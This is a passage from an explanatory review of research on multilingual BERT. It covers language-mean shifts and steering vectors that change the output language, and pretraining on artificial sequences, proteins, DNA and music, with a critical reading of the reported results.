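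Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, got closer to explaining this transfer by resetting pairs of layers to random values before fine-tuning. When they trained the model to parse English sentences, resetting the two lowest layers lowered the parsing score by only 1.0 point in English but by an average of 15.8 points in other languages. Resetting the top two lowered the English score by 0.1 points and raised the score in other languages by 1.0. The hidden states of a sentence and its translation became more similar up to about layer 5 and then less similar. They conclude that the lower layers align representations across languages and the upper layers perform the task, largely regardless of language.

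The large drop may also occur because fine-tuning on English lets the reset layers relearn how to process English but not Russian or Arabic. The lower layers may therefore matter partly because they hold what the model knows about each language separately. The similarity measurements are better evidence than the drop that languages come together in those layers.

### Moving a sentence into another language

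Multilingual BERT represents different languages similarly, but it still encodes which language the input is in. When a word in an English sentence is masked, the model almost never predicts a Chinese one. Liu, Hsu and colleagues looked for the part of the hidden state that encodes language, first in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (April 2020) and then in *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (October 2020).

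Their method begins by averaging the hidden states of all tokens in one language at one layer. They assume that the differences in meaning cancel out and that this average, the language mean, contains only what marks the language. If R₁ and R₂ are the means of the two languages, they move a hidden state h from the first language to the second with a mean difference shift (MDS):

h' = h + α(R₂ − R₁)

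The number α sets how far to move the hidden state. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers instead of 768, with an English mean of (1, 4), a Chinese mean of (5, 2) and the English word "me" at (2, 7). The difference between the means is (4, −2), so α = 1 moves "me" to (6, 5). This is 1 to the right of the Chinese mean and 3 above it, the same position "me" had relative to the English mean. If the Chinese word for "me" is near (6, 5), the model should output that word. With α = 2, the state would move to (10, 3), well past the Chinese word.

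To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the model unmasked English sentences, shifted every token's hidden state at one layer, and let the remaining layers produce an output. The table shows how many tokens switched language after a shift at layer 10, along with the French output for "The girl that can help me".

| α | Switched to Chinese | Switched to French | French output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 41.7% | girl qui can help me |
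| 2 | 90.0% | 75.7% | girl qui de help me |
| 3 | 99.5% | 96.3% | almost all commas |

In theory, α = 1 should be enough to switch the language, but it switches fewer than half of the tokens. Either the language mean doesn't capture everything that distinguishes a language, or the layers above partly undo the shift. Larger values of α switch more tokens but ruin the sentence. The switching rate ignores tokens that both languages use, such as commas, so an output of mostly commas doesn't lower it.

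Translation quality was poor. BLEU-1 scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words also appear in a human translation. The best score for English to Chinese was 23.2, and no other language pair reached 20. Even these scores are inflated, because Liu and colleagues chose the best of 12 layers and three values of α using the same sentences they reported scores on. Some of the overlap may also come from punctuation and very common words. A baseline that output only common Chinese words would have shown how much of the score they account for.

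The output never included words from a third language, and a negative α always kept it in the original language, which is better evidence for a real language direction. In the French example, the first words to change are "that", "is" and "the", while "girl" and "town" stay English. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) suggest in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* that this happens because function words are so frequent that they dominate a language's average.

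Before the lab's work, Pires and colleagues (2019) had averaged the difference between the vectors of 5,000 pairs of translated sentences. Adding this difference to an English sentence's vector let them find its German translation more than half the time in all but the lowest layers. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), by Libovický's group, had also subtracted each language's average vector, some months before the lab's first paper on the subject. The lab's contribution was to calculate the shift without translated pairs and then run the shifted states through the rest of the model to see which words it produced.

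In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, which the lab describes as concurrent work, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried a similar shift on the word vectors in the model's output layer. The correct translation came first for 10.5% of words, compared with 3.6% when they just took the nearest word. When they instead asked for the translation with a fill-in sentence ("The word … in French is"), the model got 44.9% right. Multilingual BERT therefore encodes many more translations than a constant shift can recover.

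### Does the shift improve transfer?

If language information hinders transfer, correcting for it should help. In the April paper, Liu and colleagues tested this on XNLI by shifting hidden states from each test language towards English, the language of the training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average accuracy of 58.00% over the 11 languages other than English. Freezing the lowest six layers during fine-tuning raised this to 61.80%, and adding the shift (MDS) raised it to 62.24%. Freezing accounts for most of the improvement, which fits Muller and colleagues' finding that the lower layers matter most for other languages.

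Nearly half of the 0.44-point gain from MDS comes from Vietnamese, which rose from 40.76% to 43.07%. Spanish and French got slightly worse. Liu and colleagues also chose α separately for each language using labelled examples in that language, so the method is no longer strictly zero-shot. Their baseline was low too, and a gain of less than half a point might disappear with a better one. With ordinary fine-tuning, Tanti, van der Plas and colleagues (2021) reached 66.3% on XNLI's 15 languages in *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning*. The lab's best average, including English, is about 64% over 12 of those languages.

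In October, the lab tested MDS on sentence retrieval, which means finding a sentence's translation among many candidates. They compared it with "zero-mean", which subtracts each language's mean from its hidden states. These are some of the accuracies on Tatoeba, a collection of translated sentences.

| Language | Original | Zero-mean | MDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 24.5 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Turkish | 32.9 | 32.8 | 36.8 |
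| Chinese | 68.6 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| Russian | 63.6 | 59.6 | 59.4 |
| Vietnamese | 61.0 | 51.2 | 51.5 |

MDS helped in eight of the 11 languages, but losses in the other three reduced the average gain to about 0.4 points. On BUCC, another retrieval dataset, it helped in all four languages tested.

MDS and zero-mean give surprisingly different results, given that both line up the two language means. The straight-line distance between any two sentences would be the same under either method. But the lab used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between vectors measured from the origin. Subtracting a mean leaves a shorter vector, and an error of a given size changes the angle of a short vector more. The lab gives this as the reason zero-mean did worse. The geometry is right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Libovický and colleagues also used cosine similarity and found that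 subtracting the means raised retrieval accuracy from 77.6% to 83.8%. The choice of sentences, or of the text used to calculate the means, probably matters too.

For part-of-speech tagging, both methods improved transfer in most languages. For dependency parsing, which identifies the word that each word depends on grammatically, only zero-mean helped. The lab suggests that differences in grammar are responsible, such as whether a verb comes before or after its object. This is plausible, because adding the same vector to every token can't change word order. But the comparison is uneven, because the zero-mean models were fine-tuned with adjusted hidden states, while the MDS models' hidden states were adjusted only at test time.

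Later evidence suggests that language information may not be much of an obstacle to transfer. Tanti and colleagues found that fine-tuning for part-of-speech tagging removes most of it, as a classifier's score at identifying a token's language fell from 78.3 to 0.3. When they also trained the model to hide the language, transfer got worse, and the XNLI score fell from 66.3 to about 62. Subtracting the mean also removes less language information than the lab's method assumes. After Libovický and colleagues subtracted it, a simple classifier choosing among 73 languages still identified the language of 85% of sentences, down from 96%.

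### Language directions in larger models

MDS has held up better as a way to control which language a model writes in. Researchers now call this kind of shift a steering vector, a direction they add to a model's hidden states while it runs to change its behaviour. They often calculate it as the difference between the average hidden states for examples with and without the behaviour, such as toxic and harmless text. MDS does the same with text in two languages.

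The link is especially close in work by Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, who wanted to stop chatbots from answering in the wrong language. They calculate a mean for each language and subtract the average of all the means. To move from one language to another, they take the difference between the two results. The average they subtracted cancels out, so if v₁ and v₂ are the two language means, the formula becomes:

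h' = h + α(v₂ − v₁) / |v₂ − v₁|

This is MDS divided by its length, so that α alone sets the size of the step. The method made versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 answer in the wrong language less often, while largely preserving their performance on other tasks. The lab's transfer experiments took language means from Wikipedia, which covers different subjects in different languages, so the difference between two means may partly reflect subject matter. Sterz and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same sentences translated into every language.

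Several other groups use close variants. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) subtracts the average of all other languages from the target language's mean, and *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) averages the differences between matching examples in two languages. As Liu and colleagues saw at α = 3, a push strong enough to change the language can still ruin the text. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, language steering worked in only 20 to 40% of layers when outputs that collapsed into repetition counted as failures. *LangFIR* (2026) scores methods by multiplying accuracy by BLEU, so a method can't score well just by switching language.

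The best layer for steering is still hard to predict. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes choosing the layer where about half of the variation among a model's language vectors lies along a single shared direction, so that the languages have a lot in common but remain distinct. This layer can be identified before any steering tests. The paper also reports that related languages have similar vectors in Gemma 2 9B, a pattern Libovický and colleagues had already seen in multilingual BERT's language averages.

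Other researchers look for language in individual neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) finds that language-specific neurons are concentrated in the deeper layers of recent models, and that changing their activity can change the output language. According to *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), such neurons move hidden states between a space of meanings shared by all languages and a separate space for each language. If so, MDS imitates a step that the model already performs itself. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) applies much the same idea as MDS to selected neurons, setting source-language neurons to a neutral value and target-language neurons to their usual average.

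The evidence that such changes improve transfer is mixed. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) notes that switching off language neurons badly damages a model's multilingual abilities, but cites earlier work arguing that these neurons don't help transfer. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) improved transfer by adjusting neurons, and found that the improvement depended on keeping the languages' hidden states in separate clusters. This conflicts with the lab's reason for trying zero-mean, which was that removing the differences between languages would help transfer.

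## Pretraining without human language, and using BERT on proteins, DNA and music

English and Chinese texts describe the same world, which may partly explain why multilingual BERT can transfer a skill from one language to the other. Chiang and Lee (2020) studied what pretraining transfers when its data share no meaning with the task, in *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*. They pretrained a separate 12-layer RoBERTa on each kind of data, including protein sequences, Java code and random numbers, and fine-tuned each model on eight English GLUE tasks.

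They generated one of their datasets with a simple program. At each step, it writes a new number with 40% probability, and otherwise repeats the most recent unpaired number. This gives sequences like 7 3 3 9 9 7, in which the pairs are nested like brackets. For fine-tuning, they assigned the vector the model had learned for each number to an unrelated English word piece.

| Pretraining data | Average GLUE score |
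|---|---|
| None (trained from scratch) | 0.54 |
| Amino acid sequences | 0.55 |
| Java code | 0.56 |
| Random numbers, all equally common | 0.58 |
| Random numbers, as unevenly common as English words | 0.59 |
| Nested pairs | 0.66 |
| Kannada, a language of southwestern India | 0.67 |
| English | 0.72 |

Pretraining on nested pairs of numbers worked almost as well as pretraining on a human language. Since the numbers have no meaning, Chiang and Lee inferred that the model had mostly learned to handle hierarchy and long-range dependencies. Pretraining on proteins or code hardly helped, even though both have structure, so they concluded that only some kinds of structure transfer to English.

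The long-range part of this explanation fits the data poorly. The program completes a new pair at the next step 60% of the time, and the two halves of a pair are only five tokens apart on average.

The Java result is also hard to interpret. The corpus had only 10 million tokens, so the model went through it several hundred times. Its loss was 0.03 on the code it trained on and 1.03 on other code, which suggests that it had memorised much of the corpus. Java code from the same source had worked well in *Learning Music Helps You Read* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2020), from which the lab took the idea of nested pairs. That study trained LSTMs, an older type of network, on various data, then froze them and trained only new word vectors for Spanish. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 139 after Java, 171 after nested pairs, 256 after piano music and 493 after random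 words.

Proteins use only about 20 amino acids, so pretraining on them leaves almost all of the model's 30,000 token vectors untrained. Chiang and Lee tested the effect of a small vocabulary by limiting the nested pairs to 50 different numbers, and the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Copying the 50 trained vectors over the unused ones raised it to 0.62. The same fix did not work for the protein model, so something else about protein data must also limit transfer to English.

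### Flat pairs, nested pairs and shuffled blocks

In *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2021) designed more artificial data to separate hierarchy from distance. They distinguish explicit token dependencies, where the model can work out a hidden token from one other token, from implicit ones, where it needs a group of neighbouring tokens.

| Data | Example |
|---|---|
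| Flat pairs | 7 3 7 9 3 9 |
| Nested pairs | 7 3 3 9 9 7 |
| Shuffle-4 | 59 57 60 58 12 14 11 13 |

For flat pairs, a program writes every number twice and shuffles the sequence, so pairs can cross. If one 9 is hidden, the model can find it by looking for the number that appears only once. For Shuffle-4, the program takes four consecutive numbers, shuffles them, and then repeats this from a different starting number. If 58 is hidden, the model can infer it from 57, 59 and 60 together, but not from any one of them alone.

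This time the model had eight layers and 41 million parameters. The next table shows the average gain over training from scratch, in points, on six GLUE tasks. The last column leaves out STS-B, the task of rating how similar two sentences are in meaning.

| Pretraining data | Average gain | Gain on STS-B | Average gain without STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.5 | 65.1 | 11.5 |
| Kannada | 14.7 | 55.0 | 6.7 |
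| Flat pairs, any distance | 14.5 | 58.5 | 5.7 |
| Flat pairs, at most 6 apart | 13.5 | 55.3 | 5.2 |
| Flat pairs, at most 2 apart | 7.2 | 19.9 | 4.6 |
| Nested pairs | 12.0 | 43.4 | 5.8 |
| Shuffle-64 | 12.4 | 49.7 | 5.0 |
| Shuffle-6 | 6.4 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Shuffle-4 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Random, English word frequencies | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Random, all equally common | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.0 |

Pretraining on flat pairs, which have no hierarchy, works at least as well as pretraining on nested pairs. This weakens the first paper's explanation, although the two datasets also differ in distance. When flat pairs can be any distance apart, their halves are nearly 40 tokens apart on average, compared with five for nested pairs. Limiting flat pairs to at most six tokens apart makes the comparison fairer, and they still do no worse than nested pairs overall.

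The claim that flat pairs rival a human language depends heavily on STS-B, which contributes about two thirds of their total gain. STS-B has only 5,700 training examples, and the model trained from scratch scores 18.6 on it, which leaves a lot of room to improve. Without STS-B, flat pairs still come close to Kannada, but both give only about half the benefit of English.

Chiang and Lee also report that longer dependencies help more, which is similar to the lab's finding that multilingual BERT needs long contexts. This result, too, comes largely from STS-B. Without that task, Shuffle-64 is no better than Shuffle-6, and lengthening flat pairs from 2 tokens to any distance adds only about a point.

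MRPC, a small paraphrase task, adds little reliable evidence. About 68% of its test pairs are paraphrases, so labeling every pair a paraphrase gives an F1 of about 81. The flat-pair model gained 7.5 points on MRPC but still reached only 78. Apart from MRPC, most of its benefit is a 16-point gain on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. On SST-2, the film review task, it did slightly worse than training from scratch. The large gains are therefore on tasks that compare two texts, where it helps to detect that a word in one also appears in the other, and pretraining on flat pairs trains a very similar skill.

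Some direct evidence suggests that such habits carry over. Chiang and Lee gave the models English sentences and measured which word's prediction became most uncertain when they hid the middle word along with the word being predicted. For the Shuffle-4 model, it was usually a word within three positions of the middle, the same range that its pretraining required.

Pretraining on random data raised the average score by 4 or 5 points in the first paper and by almost nothing in the second. The first used a larger model but fine-tuned it with only one random seed per task. The second averaged three seeds and dropped two tasks known for unstable scores. Chiang and Lee say that their later findings also held in preliminary runs with a 12-layer model, so chance is a more likely explanation for the difference than model size. Other work also gives little reason to expect a benefit from random data.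 In *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, Ri and Tsuruoka (2022) found that it could leave a network worse than random weights, because context is useless for predicting random tokens and the network learns to ignore it.

Whether hierarchy helps also depends on how the data represent a pair. Ri and Tsuruoka replaced the two identical numbers with different opening and closing tokens, such as "<5" and "5>", since related words in a sentence are rarely identical. A transformer, the type of network that BERT uses, then had a perplexity of 160.6 on English with nested pairs, compared with 175.7 with flat pairs. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) also used separate opening and closing tokens and matched the distances between paired tokens, but found that crossing pairs beat nested ones in English, Japanese and Basque. Their model was much larger and kept learning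 during the English stage, whereas Ri and Tsuruoka froze theirs. In both studies, paired data beat random data.

### A shortcut through shared words

If the models mainly learn to find matching words, they should fail when matching words are misleading. Chiang and Lee tested this with QNLI-Adv, which pairs each question with a copy of itself. A question doesn't answer itself, so the right response is always "no".

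| Pretraining data | QNLI | QNLI-Adv |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5% | 64.8% |
| Kannada | 76.8% | 8.6% |
| Nested pairs | 79.4% | 1.0% |
| Shuffle-4 | 71.1% | 1.1% |
| None | 62.1% | 0.1% |
| English word-pair frequencies (bigrams) | 59.8% | 53.8% |

In ordinary QNLI, a sentence that answers a question often repeats its words. For example, "Where was Ada Lovelace born?" shares four words with "Ada Lovelace was born in London." A model can therefore classify many examples correctly by predicting "yes" whenever the overlap is high. A copied question has the highest possible overlap, and the nested-pair model predicted "yes" for 99% of the copies, so its 79.4% on QNLI is poor evidence that it understands questions.

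Random guessing would get about half of QNLI-Adv right, so the bigram model's 53.8% doesn't show that it learned to avoid this trap. The model is also only about 10 points above chance on ordinary QNLI. A model that always answered "no" would score 100% on QNLI-Adv. The test would be more informative if it also included sentences that contain copied words and do answer the question.

English pretraining teaches a model things that the artificial data don't, probably including which words occur together. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa on English with the words of every sentence shuffled. After fine-tuning on normal English, it scored only 3.3 points lower on average than a normally pretrained model. When they instead drew words at random by frequency, which also removed the information about which words share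 a sentence, the loss was 18 points. Chiang and Lee's bigram data could not pass on this kind of knowledge, because fine-tuning gave each token's vector to an unrelated word.

### BERT on proteins, DNA and music

Kao and Lee (2021), in *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?*, reversed the experiment by pretraining on language and fine-tuning on proteins, DNA and music. They assigned each amino acid an arbitrary English word piece, so a protein became a string of unrelated words. They did the same for the four letters of DNA and the 128 pitches in a collection of piano music. The tasks included predicting how stable a protein is and who composed a piano piece.

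| Tasks | From scratch | BERT-base | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins (3 tasks) | 49.5 | 64.4 | 69.3 |
| DNA (4 tasks) | 77.7 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| Composer (1 task) | 22.8 | 35.7 | none available |

The protein specialist, PLUS, has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on protein sequences, so BERT gets about three quarters of the benefit of specialised pretraining without being pretrained on proteins. The DNA comparison is easier for BERT, because the specialist there has under a million parameters. As with STS-B, one task accounts for much of the result. Two thirds of BERT's gain on proteins comes from predicting fluorescence, where it scores 58.4 and the model trained from scratch scores 28.4.

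RoBERTa, ALBERT and a Chinese BERT also beat training from scratch in all three fields. On proteins, BERT-large only matched a model of the same size trained from scratch, and on DNA it did worse. Its scores also varied widely between runs. The training settings may be at fault, because Kao and Lee chose the learning rate using 12-layer models and did not take the common precaution with deep networks of raising it gradually at the start of training.

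BERT learns faster than the untrained models and also tends to generalize better. When Kao and Lee used just 1% of the training data, both BERT and the untrained models fitted that data almost perfectly, but BERT did better on new examples in most tasks.

To look for a reason, they compared the last-layer hidden states of different models on the same proteins before fine-tuning. On the fluorescence data, the similarity was 0.729 between BERT and PLUS, 0.598 between BERT and a model with random weights, and 0.461 between PLUS and the random model. BERT therefore already processes proteins somewhat like a model trained on them. But its hidden states resemble those of both other models more than those two resemble each other, so part of the 0.729 may reflect some general property of BERT's hidden states unrelated to proteins.

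Several other explanations failed. In almost every layer, BERT's attention patterns were further from those of PLUS than from those of a random model. Three theories about what makes a network easy to train also failed, because BERT or ALBERT did not meet the conditions of each theory.

Hierarchy explains at most part of the benefit. Models pretrained on nested pairs averaged 57.0 on the protein tasks, compared with 50.3 for flat pairs, 49.3 for random data and 60.4 for Kannada. Nested pairs did better than flat pairs on all three protein tasks but had no advantage on GLUE. Kao and Lee don't explain the difference, and distance could be involved here too. The best choice of artificial data evidently depends on the task, so GLUE alone can't show what pretraining transfers in general.

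### Why the token vectors matter

Kao and Lee also scrambled GLUE by replacing every word piece with the one 1,000 places further along in BERT's vocabulary. "His healthy sense of satire" became text beginning "canadian franzme 1988pia". BERT averaged 66.6 on the scrambled version, compared with 80.9 on normal GLUE. A model trained from scratch on the scrambled version averaged 53.2.

When they kept GLUE in normal English but reset BERT's token vectors to random values, the average score fell to 55.9. Surprisingly, BERT did better when every word had the wrong vector than when every word had a random one. Chiang and Lee got a similar result with their artificial data, where resetting the vectors lowered the model's performance to that of a model trained from scratch.

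The benefit of pretraining therefore can't come from the layers alone. It also can't depend entirely on word meanings, because the scrambled vectors belonged to the wrong words. The most likely explanation is that the layers learn to work with vectors of a certain size and arrangement, which even a wrong word's vector has. When Kao and Lee used BERT's spare tokens, which never appear in its pretraining text, the benefit disappeared.

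Resetting the vectors does less harm when there are few to relearn. On DNA, which has only four letters, it lowered BERT's average score by less than a point. Later work shows that more training text can also make up for the reset. When data was limited, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) avoided the problem by giving each new word a vector drawn at random from those the model had already learned.

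### Pre-pretraining

Chiang and Lee used artificial data in place of human language. More recent work trains briefly on artificial data before ordinary pretraining. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) calls this "pre-pretraining" and cites Chiang and Lee as a forerunner. The artificial language that worked best in that paper, k-Shuffle Dyck, is similar to flat pairs, with brackets that must close but may cross. Training on it first let a 1-billion-parameter model reach the same loss with 33% fewer tokens. Training first on random strings made the model worse, and so did training too long on a useful artificial language.

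In one run described in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026), a model needed 25,000 training steps on ordinary text to reach a certain loss. When it was first trained for 500 steps on an artificial language with grammar-like rules, it needed about 15,755 steps on ordinary text. The saving in total steps, including the 500 artificial-language steps, was 1 − (15,755 + 500) / 25,000, or 35%.

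The artificial data does not have to resemble language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule, and reports that they work better than web text for this first stage. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses the output of simple algorithms and finds that the benefits last through fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues thought that the brackets prepare a model for grammar, but the largest test so far points to something closer to word matching. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. Crossing brackets raised the average on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and by 0.6 at 7 billion. Scores on telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences rose in some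 cases and fell in others. The models became better at repeating a list from earlier in a passage in all 12 combinations of model size and training text in the main experiment, though only seven of these gains were larger than the variation between checkpoints.

Set, a task in which the model removes duplicates from a list, lowered the average by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model only has to remember whether a token has appeared, not find where. This explanation fits the results for flat pairs, but it is based on only one task that lowered the average.

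Two papers from August 2026 give very different impressions of how reliable the method is. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a 254-million-parameter model on formal logical derivations, then discarded its token vectors and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of text. The model reached 80% accuracy on a set of 17 language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens than a model without the logic stage, and finished at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the model without it. However, the choice of tasks favours the method, because Cheng and colleagues kept only those on which at least one pre-pretrained model had reached 80%. Perplexity, which does not depend on this selection, improved by about 1%.

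In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) ran each experiment with three random seeds, across six European languages and two tokenizers. For their smallest models, 20 of the 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and artificial data improved the model in all three runs, six made it worse in all three, and the other 22 helped or hurt depending on the seed. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations. Languages in which more grammatical links cross did not benefit more from crossing brackets, which is further evidence against the idea that the brackets teach grammar. These models saw only 655 million tokens of text, so the results may not apply to longer training. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated only one of their comparisons with several seeds.
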